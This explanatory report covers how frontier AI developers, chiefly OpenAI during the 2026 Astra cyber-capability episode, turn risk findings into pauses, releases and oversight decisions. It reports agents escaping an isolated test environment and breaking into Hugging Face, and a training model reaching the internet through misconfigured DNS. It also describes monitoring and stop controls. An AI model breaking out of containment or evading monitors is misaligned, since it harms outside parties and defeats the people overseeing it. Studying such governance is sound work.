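# How AI developers connect risk analysis to operational decisions

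## What does it mean to link risk analysis to operational decisions?

Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) employ people to work out what harm those models could do. Some test whether a new model could help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. Others monitor running models for misbehaviour, or investigate customers who seem to be using a model for fraud or attacks. A risk analysis unit is a team whose main product is an assessment of threats or hazards for others to act on. The people who train, release, restrict and shut down models usually work in other teams, with different managers and deadlines.

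Linking risk analysis to operational decisions means setting up a company so that findings reach someone who can act on them in time for action to help, and so that the analysts learn what happened as a result. Most of this work is organisational, such as setting reporting lines, time limits and rules about who can stop which activities. Uncertain evidence makes it harder, because a manager who would rather not act can usually find a reason to wait for a better test.

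### The decisions a developer takes

An operational decision is a decision to start, continue, release, restrict, pause or stop a model, a workload (a job running on the company's computers) or a user's access, or to notify an outside party. OpenAI made almost every kind of operational decision in the summer of 2026, so that period provides useful examples.

In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) were taking a hacking test when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It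 also ran no reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Ending a hold takes a second decision, which OpenAI made on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's next model, Astra, was unusually good at hacking, so the company delayed its release and voluntarily told the US administration about the delay, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra soon, with the most advanced hacking functions going first to a small group of testers. OpenAI also limits access for individual users. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses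 as higher risk, and a ban removes a user's access entirely.

Outsiders know far less about how AI developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, before or without public release. The April version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for such decisions. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. By November 2026, OpenAI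 was treating internal deployment as a separate stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* prioritizes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

### What each team knows

Companies divide the work differently, but five teams recur, and each has a view that the others lack.

| Team | Its work | What it knows first-hand | What it tends not to know |
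|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests a model's capabilities and behaviour before a decision | What the model can do when experts push it | How people use it in practice |
| Monitoring | Watches models and users in operation, handles alerts | What the model did last night, and in which job | Whether an odd event fits a known capability |
| Threat investigation | Traces the people behind suspicious accounts | Who misuses models, and for what | What the next model will make possible |
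| Security | Protects networks, test environments and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Which systems a model could reach | How skilled the model is at reaching them |
| Deployment | Releases the model, sets access, runs the service | Who has access, which safeguards are on, when the launch is | How sure the evaluators are |

If an alert shows that a model in training has reached the internet, no single team knows enough to judge how serious the event is. Monitoring staff know that it happened, security staff know which security gap the model went through, and evaluators know whether the model is capable enough to do damage once outside.

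Pooling the facts is also technically hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that most tests examine one model in isolation, realistic tests are slow and expensive, and predicting real-world harm from a score remains difficult. Data from after release (where companies use a model, how people use the applications built on it, what incidents follow) are patchy. The paper lists combining test results, usage data and incident reports into one estimate of risk as an open problem. Until someone solves it, somebody in the company has to combine them by judgement.

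### From signal to action

A finding passes through six steps. It begins as a signal, which is any observation that a risk may differ from what the company believed, such as a test score, an automated alert, a customer complaint, or a call from a journalist. Analysts assess whether the signal is real and how much harm could follow. They then recommend what to do and by when. Someone with authority makes the decision. Other people, often engineers who took no part in the discussion, carry out the action. The last step is feedback, in which somebody checks whether the action worked and tells the analysts, who use the result as the starting point for their next assessment.

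Developers' own procedures roughly follow this pattern. For safety incidents, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out detection, triage by severity, investigation, containment, longer-term repair, and a check on whether the company must report the incident to an authority. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has three stages (anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; decide), and findings at any stage can prompt a review involving senior decision-makers.

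General risk management standards divide the process differently, into stages that Ziosi and colleagues summarise as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model, but in the standards it means comparing an estimate of risk with criteria the organisation set beforehand, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company can therefore test its models without ever making that comparison.

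Such criteria belong naturally in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and six contained both. Five had only one of the two; Amazon's, for instance, had conditions only for halting deployment. Only the policy of Cohere, a developer of language models, had neither.

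*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes what a usable criterion would look like. The company first sets a risk tolerance, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, which is a stand-in for how well the protections work. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. Fixing any two of the three values (the tolerance and the two thresholds) determines the third. Astra's refusal rate could serve as a control indicator. It refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Under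 the proposal, OpenAI would have to decide in advance what percentage is enough. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of a harm. A safeguard is a specific mitigation applied to a model or its surroundings, such as a filter, an access limit or a monitor. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and it is what the decision-maker accepts or refuses. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigation brings the risk down. This rule depends heavily on what counts as acceptable, and OpenAI describes even the question of whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence.

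Developers can make that judgement more rigorous with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as something to build towards. But a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

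### One finding, followed along the path

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator runs forty hacking tasks on an unreleased model. Her team expected it to solve about ten, as the previous model did, but it solves twenty-six. Release is three weeks away, several hundred employees already use the model to write code, and training of its successor has begun.

She spends the weekend checking whether the result could be wrong. The model may have seen the answers in training, so she writes new tasks based on recently disclosed flaws, and it solves most of those too. Her team concludes that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the hacking threshold in the company's framework. It recommends confining the model to isolated machines, delaying the release and holding the successor's training run until its environment is more secure. On Monday an executive agrees. Engineers cut off staff access,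 the deployment team postpones the release, and two weeks later the evaluators test the model again with the new safeguards turned on.

OpenAI's response to Astra is a partial example of this link. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, because it was concerned that Astra had seen older ones in training. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI therefore acted before it had confirmed the risk, which is sensible when a pause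 does less harm than a breach. It did not name who made the recommendation or who took the decision, so the steps between the analysis and the pause remain unclear.

The invented finding could just as easily have led to no action. Suppose the evaluator posts her result in a channel that two hundred people read. The security staff assume it is a research matter, the researchers assume it is a release matter, and the release manager assumes that security is handling it. Campos and colleagues recommend that the company name a risk owner, a senior manager answerable for one particular risk, and keep a register of each risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, and an action plan with dates. They also point out that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news upward, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a risk.

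Or suppose she tells the product manager for the coding tool. He believes her and can postpone his own launch, but he has no say over the training run. She needs to escalate the finding, which means passing it to someone with more authority under a rule that sets when and how fast. Without the rule, whether the finding reaches that person depends on her nerve. Outsiders cannot always tell who should receive such a finding. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, recommended in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority.

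When a problem must be dealt with in minutes, even quick escalation is too slow, so someone needs stop authority, the right to halt an activity without first getting the agreement of the people running it. OpenAI came close to granting it in August. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. However, OpenAI did not say whether the safety and security teams may stop a run if the researchers object.

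A finding can also come too late to prevent anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it occurred. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. This time the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was an easy test, because the system was built in response to the same incident. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfigured DNS service (DNS turns site names into network addresses) to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In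 the invented case, employees got the model before anyone had tested it for hacking. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

Finally, an overnight job may keep calling the model under an old credential after the executive has given the order and everyone assumes it has been carried out. OpenAI has built a tool that reduces this risk. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's Control Room can stop further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a project has no off switch of its own. Someone still has to confirm that nothing is running and test whether the new restrictions hold.

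### Two senses of "multi-party"

Linking risk analysis to decisions involves several parties in two senses. Within a company, the parties are teams, such as the three paged by OpenAI's alarm. They may disagree, but they share an employer, and someone above them can settle the disagreement.

Links between organisations involve developers, outside evaluators, business partners and governments, and usually no one has authority over all of them. When OpenAI announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, it also promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers for the riskier work. An outside evaluator that confirmed the invented finding could not delay the release, but it could tell the developer, and perhaps the public if its contract allowed. Even that freedom can be limited. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research on audits in which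 the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

### Three design choices

Every developer that builds such a link settles three questions, sometimes without noticing.

A company can give assessment and mitigation to the same team or to separate teams. If the team that discovered the hacking skill also builds the filter against it, the team knows the weakness well but ends up evaluating its own work. Campos and colleagues argue for a related separation, between the senior managers who decide about a risk and the staff who advise and challenge them. Staff whose job is to question risk owners' judgements form a challenge function. The two separations are easy to confuse, but a company can have either without the other.

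Analysts can also work in one central unit for the whole company or be embedded in the research, security and product teams. An evaluator embedded with the coding tool would have known from the start about the several hundred employees using the model. A central unit would have been more likely to notice that the successor was already in training. Many older industries combine the two arrangements, for instance through the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who own the risk, those who advise and challenge them, and internal auditors who check both.

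The remaining choice is whether the analysts' conclusion is advisory or binding. An executive can release the model despite an advisory objection, but a binding one delays the release until the analysts or a designated higher body lift it. The Future of Life Institute has asked OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's internal safety advisers. Binding authority gives every launch team a reason to lobby the analysts, and it gives the analysts a reason to want more proof before they object, so it may be less safe than it sounds.

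## How do AI developers pass risk findings to the people who decide?

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reads the test results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, accepts or rejects the recommendation. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also leave the final decision to executives, but they differ in who must see the evidence first and who hears about the decision afterwards. OpenAI's written procedure is detailed enough to follow step by step, and its Astra model strained that procedure in August 2026.

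### OpenAI's two reports

The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). The first version, from December 2023, set up a Preparedness team to study dangerous capabilities and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee safety measures, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The current version covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with two thresholds. A model at "High" makes an existing way of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at "Critical" creates a new way with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

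OpenAI starts by running automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model before deployment. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that signals the model may have become dangerous. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, along with the best supporting software they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since outsiders may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Staff then send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the scores and anything that affects how to interpret them.

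The group can respond in three ways. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the matching safeguards. It can decide that the model has not crossed it, which ends the review. Or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might mean weeks of attacks on the model by human experts, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organisation. The group has to weigh more than the score, including how good the tests were, so two reasonable groups could read the same report and reach different conclusions.

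If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could come about in the deployment under discussion and matches each one with safeguards. It also gives evidence that those safeguards work, an estimate of the residual risk, and any notable limits of the information. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose different conditions. OpenAI starts building protections as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding.

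The group also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor's model already offers the same dangerous help with weaker protections, OpenAI's release adds less risk than it otherwise would. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own safeguards then, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. The argument is logical, but it means that OpenAI can respond less strongly to a finding about its own model because of something another company did.

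Most of this procedure concerns deployment. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to significant changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and to updates that turn out much more capable than expected. It also applies to agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. Training comes in later. OpenAI can choose to assess a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest severe risk, and it requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches Critical. (Security controls, which protect the model from theft, apply during development from High upwards.)

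### Who has the last word at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or a designated person, appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The group is supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership can also decide without the participation of the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

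One argument for this design is that someone has to weigh safety against the company's other goals, and a chief executive who makes that decision openly is easier to hold responsible than a committee. Short terms also bring in new people, and a group that cannot delay decisions is less of a problem in an emergency. But members presumably know that if they object often, they may not get a second term. The chief executive also has commercial reasons to prefer one answer. While OpenAI was deciding how to release Astra, it was seeking customers for defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune described as a critical revenue stream and a main priority for the company's new chief revenue officer.

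The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's chief executive, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to the Foundation, the committee covers safety and security across all of OpenAI. The Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee alongside its chair, Zico Kolter. Christiano came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, so he can read a Capabilities Report more critically than many company directors could. Under the framework, the committee "can review" decisions, but leadership does not have to wait for it, and a reversal after a public release may come too late to help.

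Other staff also contribute risk findings. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitor how people use its models, act against violations and pass what they learn to the safety teams that work on models before release. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. This access is a modest check on executives, because one who overrules the group has to expect that colleagues will find out.

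### What OpenAI added in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said its *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework also covers much less severe harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Analysts can use this record to see in advance which later findings should reopen the decision.

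The new framework also makes one company in the group, OpenAI OpCo, legally responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland, legally responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. So a decision about one model can fall under two boards, and OpenAI does not explain what would happen if they disagreed. It refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it makes deployment decisions.

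OpenAI handles incidents through a different route. Strange events in a running model go to response teams under its internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff judge severity and which teams they notify. A separate plan may apply to some cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI has published a summary of the first plan but no severity levels, time limits or names of the roles with authority to act. The summary also doesn't specify whether a serious incident must go to the Safety Advisory Group. For models covered by EU law, there is at least an indirect link, because a serious incident can undermine the case for accepting the model's risks, and OpenAI must then reassess those risks and update its report on the model.

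By November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review as a condition for moving a model from research to internal use, and then to release. This partly fills a gap in the older framework, which covered only some internal deployments. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the resulting decisions. OpenAI wrote only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 procedure is stricter because it sends every covered deployment to the group. OpenAI may have meant that routine cases do not need the group's review.

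On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page around 10 November did not include a rewrite. In September, OpenAI said that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety documentation during training. The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force, although OpenAI's practice now clearly goes beyond it.

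### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together. The officer's job was to make sure the company designed and carried out the policy effectively. Evaluators wrote a Capability Report arguing that a model was still safely below a threshold and making recommendations about deployment. The two officials then judged whether the argument held and settled any questions about deployment. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to send the decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

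Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer formally has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer approves training and deployment decisions, while the group only advises on them. How much this matters depends on who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models extremely well and had the standing to disagree with the chief executive, but he also led much of the research he was supposed to check. An outsider would have been more independent, but would have known the models less well and had less standing.

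The board and the trust receive the evidence before the company acts, which gives them a chance to object. OpenAI's framework contains no such step. However, the board and the trust are told about the decision without having to approve it, and they would need time and expert help to find a flaw in a long technical report that two senior officials had already accepted.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, kept the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust but changed the document they use. It introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how its models' capabilities, the threats it worries about and its protections fit together, and estimates the overall risk. Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months, with some redactions. A report written on a regular schedule is less exposed to pressure from a launch date and can cover risks that come from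 several models together, but an important new model can arrive between reports. The same version dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so decision-makers now have more discretion in responding to a worrying Risk Report.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind sends risk findings to standing committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection, and sets earlier alert thresholds to give the company time to prepare. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reached an alert threshold, the company drew up a response plan and sent it for approval to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version extended safety case reviews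 from public releases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Committees can draw on more kinds of expertise than a single executive has. But with three possible councils, an evaluator may not know which one makes the final decision, which fits the Future of Life Institute's complaint about unclear authority.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, which shares a title with OpenAI's later document, sets out a simpler procedure. Staff send the capability test results to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. They attach a recommendation, which must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates decide. The process falls under Microsoft's ordinary corporate controls, including internal audit and board oversight. An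 old company has an advantage here because its auditors already have access and routinely ask for records.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had research or product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines where needed. A leadership team could then ask for more information, require further mitigation or approve the release. The company's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* continues this arrangement with a review by senior decision-makers. Meta has not published a list of members for either group.

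xAI published the least about its decision process. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it said that it intended to name risk owners for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. A named owner solves one common problem, since a worried evaluator at least knows whom to call. But the company did not explain whether a risk owner could delay a release or only argue for a delay.

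| Developer | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness and other safety teams | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Release; some internal deployment; training at Critical level |
| Anthropic | Evaluators, in written reports | Authors of the report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Training and deployment |
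| Google DeepMind | Evaluators, using alert thresholds | Not named | Governance councils | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework works | Release; some large internal deployments; possible hold on development |
| Microsoft | Staff who run the capability tests | Staff, in a written case for deployment | Executive officers or delegates | Internal audit and board | Deployment; pause in development if the risk cannot be reduced |
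| Meta | Research or product teams, with other reviewers | Not named | Leadership team | Not named | Development and release |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not named | Not named | Not named | Mainly release |

The table covers only written rules, so a company with a blank cell may still have a sensible unwritten practice. A written rule is still more useful to an employee who finds an alarming result outside working hours, because they can look up how to report it.

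### Astra, from finding to release

OpenAI's Astra model is the best public example of a finding passing through one of these routes. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, and it announced the finding the next day. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. The delay of Astra may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

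The pause covered only internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model weights. OpenAI also put automated monitors on all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky work.

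This pause is easy to confuse with others from the same weeks, when OpenAI held back several kinds of work for overlapping reasons. At the time, the company was still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters, if they could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in | Gradually, after a review of each workload |
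| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Finding of 7 August | As each workload met the standard; many were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Need for a safer training environment and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
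| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not explained separately | Still on hold on 1 September |

On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as part of its response to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it linked the pause to the break-in alone. The difference matters because a response to a break-in shows much less about how evaluation findings lead to decisions than a response to a test result does. Only the pause of 7 August followed clearly and directly from an evaluation.

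By 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was sensible because it needed that research to decide whether the other work could resume. It also ran smaller training jobs to check the model's behaviour and the company's protections before restarting the largest run.

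OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring system had earlier failed to cover the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest, so underestimating the model also left it without the system most likely to reveal the mistake. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, even if nobody expects the particular job to be dangerous.

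On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By then the evidence was strong. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In the newer version, which OpenAI built to rule out memorised answers, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and built working attacks that broke out of the browser and took full control of the operating system.

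In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, so the public learned of the danger and the solution on the same day. After the first small group of testers, more defenders would get the advanced hacking functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also expected its filters to block some legitimate work at launch and said it would adjust them later. A company that is unsure of its safeguards should block too much rather than too little.

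It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had any such model. It designated Astra as Critical without publishing an update, and it never fully stopped development.

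About ten weeks before 7 August, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* said that the company had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had applied that practice in full to Astra, the rule about halting would have applied from 7 August, even though the company can point out that it did not yet know whether the model was Critical. A better defence is that the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and that OpenAI specified stricter controls that week and added to them later in the month. The wording probably allows this, but it meant that OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed while it already had one and wanted to release it. Outsiders also have little to check, because the framework's appendix describes protections only for High models.

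OpenAI still deserves credit for making the first decision quickly. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The written threshold seems to have helped, because the company already had a reason to act when the evaluators could no longer rule out Critical.

### What the documents leave out

OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee in any of its three posts about these events. The framework has a fast track for cases where the company's understanding of a model suddenly changes, and the night of 6 August looks like such a case. OpenAI has not said whether it used the fast track, whether the chief executive overruled anyone, or whether the committee reviewed the 28 August restart beforehand. The formal process may have worked as intended, or a few executives may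 have settled everything in a call and completed the paperwork later.

Some of the gaps are in the rules themselves. OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders but gives no names, minimum size or required share of members from safety teams. If most members run products or research, the group is closer to a meeting of the people responsible for the risks than to a body that challenges them. The framework sets no deadline for the group to answer a Capabilities Report, and even under the fast track, the group only has to handle a report "urgently". By contrast, the rule for monitoring alerts gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false.

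OpenAI's advisory group has no voting rules because its chair decides. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but not to record who disagreed. It also does not have to announce when the chief executive rejects a recommendation. It publishes its reasons for major deployments, but readers could not tell from them whether the advisers had agreed.

In a lawsuit, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, and he counted the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. Minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would be among the most useful evidence for either side if they record objections. If they don't, a recommendation that barely survived a long argument will look to the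 chief executive just like one that everybody supported.

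## Should the people who assess a risk be separate from those who reduce it?

The idea of separating the people who assess a risk from those who reduce it comes from the intuition that an adviser is more likely to object to a launch if she did not build its safeguards. Environmental agencies, food regulators and intelligence services have argued about the idea for decades, partly because they use "separation" to mean three different arrangements.

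Conceptual separation means first estimating how large a risk is, then separately deciding what to do about it. One person can do both if she writes down her estimate before starting on the decision. Under organisational separation, different teams within one organisation handle the two tasks, as in US aviation, which pairs analysis teams with implementation teams. Under institutional separation, two bodies handle them, each with its own leaders and budget. Even with two teams, the decision can influence the estimate, for instance if the evaluators lower it because the launch seems worth the risk.

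Regulators call the two jobs risk assessment and risk management, where management includes both deciding what to do about a risk and carrying out the decision. AI developers usually divide management further, because the engineer who builds a filter is rarely the executive who approves the release. Lessons from regulation therefore apply only partly to AI companies. Regulators mostly wanted to protect scientists from political pressure, whereas an evaluator at an AI company may need protection from pressure to meet a launch date, or from her own pride in a filter she helped build.

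### The argument for separation

The argument has three premises:

1. People who have to fix or ship something tend to judge it safer than other people would on the same evidence.
2. If those people also write the assessments, the assessments drift towards reassurance over time.
3. Distance between the two jobs prevents the drift, and the benefit outweighs the cost.

The first premise has decent experimental support from outside AI. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. People who had to argue for the injured rider predicted a larger award than those who had to argue for the driver. The gap was much smaller when people read the file before they learned which side they were on. A lawsuit exercise is very different from a hacking evaluation,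 but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to have evaluators write down their estimate before they learn the launch date.

At an AI company, the people who assess a risk and the people who reduce it rarely have the same evidence. An engineer may rate a risk lower than the evaluators do because she knows what her filter catches, so a disagreement between the teams is weak evidence of bias. People whose full-time job is finding hazards can also be biased toward overstating them, since managers will blame them for missing a hazard but seldom for causing a needless delay.

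The second premise is harder to test, because drift only shows up over several models and developers publish little for outsiders to compare. Drift is at least plausible, because each time a company releases a model with a known weakness and nothing bad happens, the next assessor has more reason to treat the weakness as normal. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) relied partly on this kind of reasoning. It argued that earlier models had behaved after release much as they had in testing, and that Opus 4 was not very different from them. This is sensible evidence, because a model that faked good behaviour in tests would probably act differently once released. But a company that repeated the argument for every new model could eventually release one very different from any it had carefully examined.

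Anthropic dealt with this by listing conditions that would call the report's conclusions into doubt for a later model. One was training a new model with at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes. Another was a jump in reasoning ability equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. The company applied the list to its newer models and decided the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. A team that both assesses and reduces risk can guard against drift this way, provided it writes the conditions down before it wants to release the next model.

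Governments have tested the third premise for longest, by trying several degrees of distance.

### How far regulators went

Around 1980, critics accused US agencies of distorting their science to justify rules they had already decided to make. Congress asked for a study of, among other things, whether to move risk assessment into a separate body. The National Academy of Sciences published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators still call the Red Book. The Red Book recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it, but it did not recommend separate institutions.

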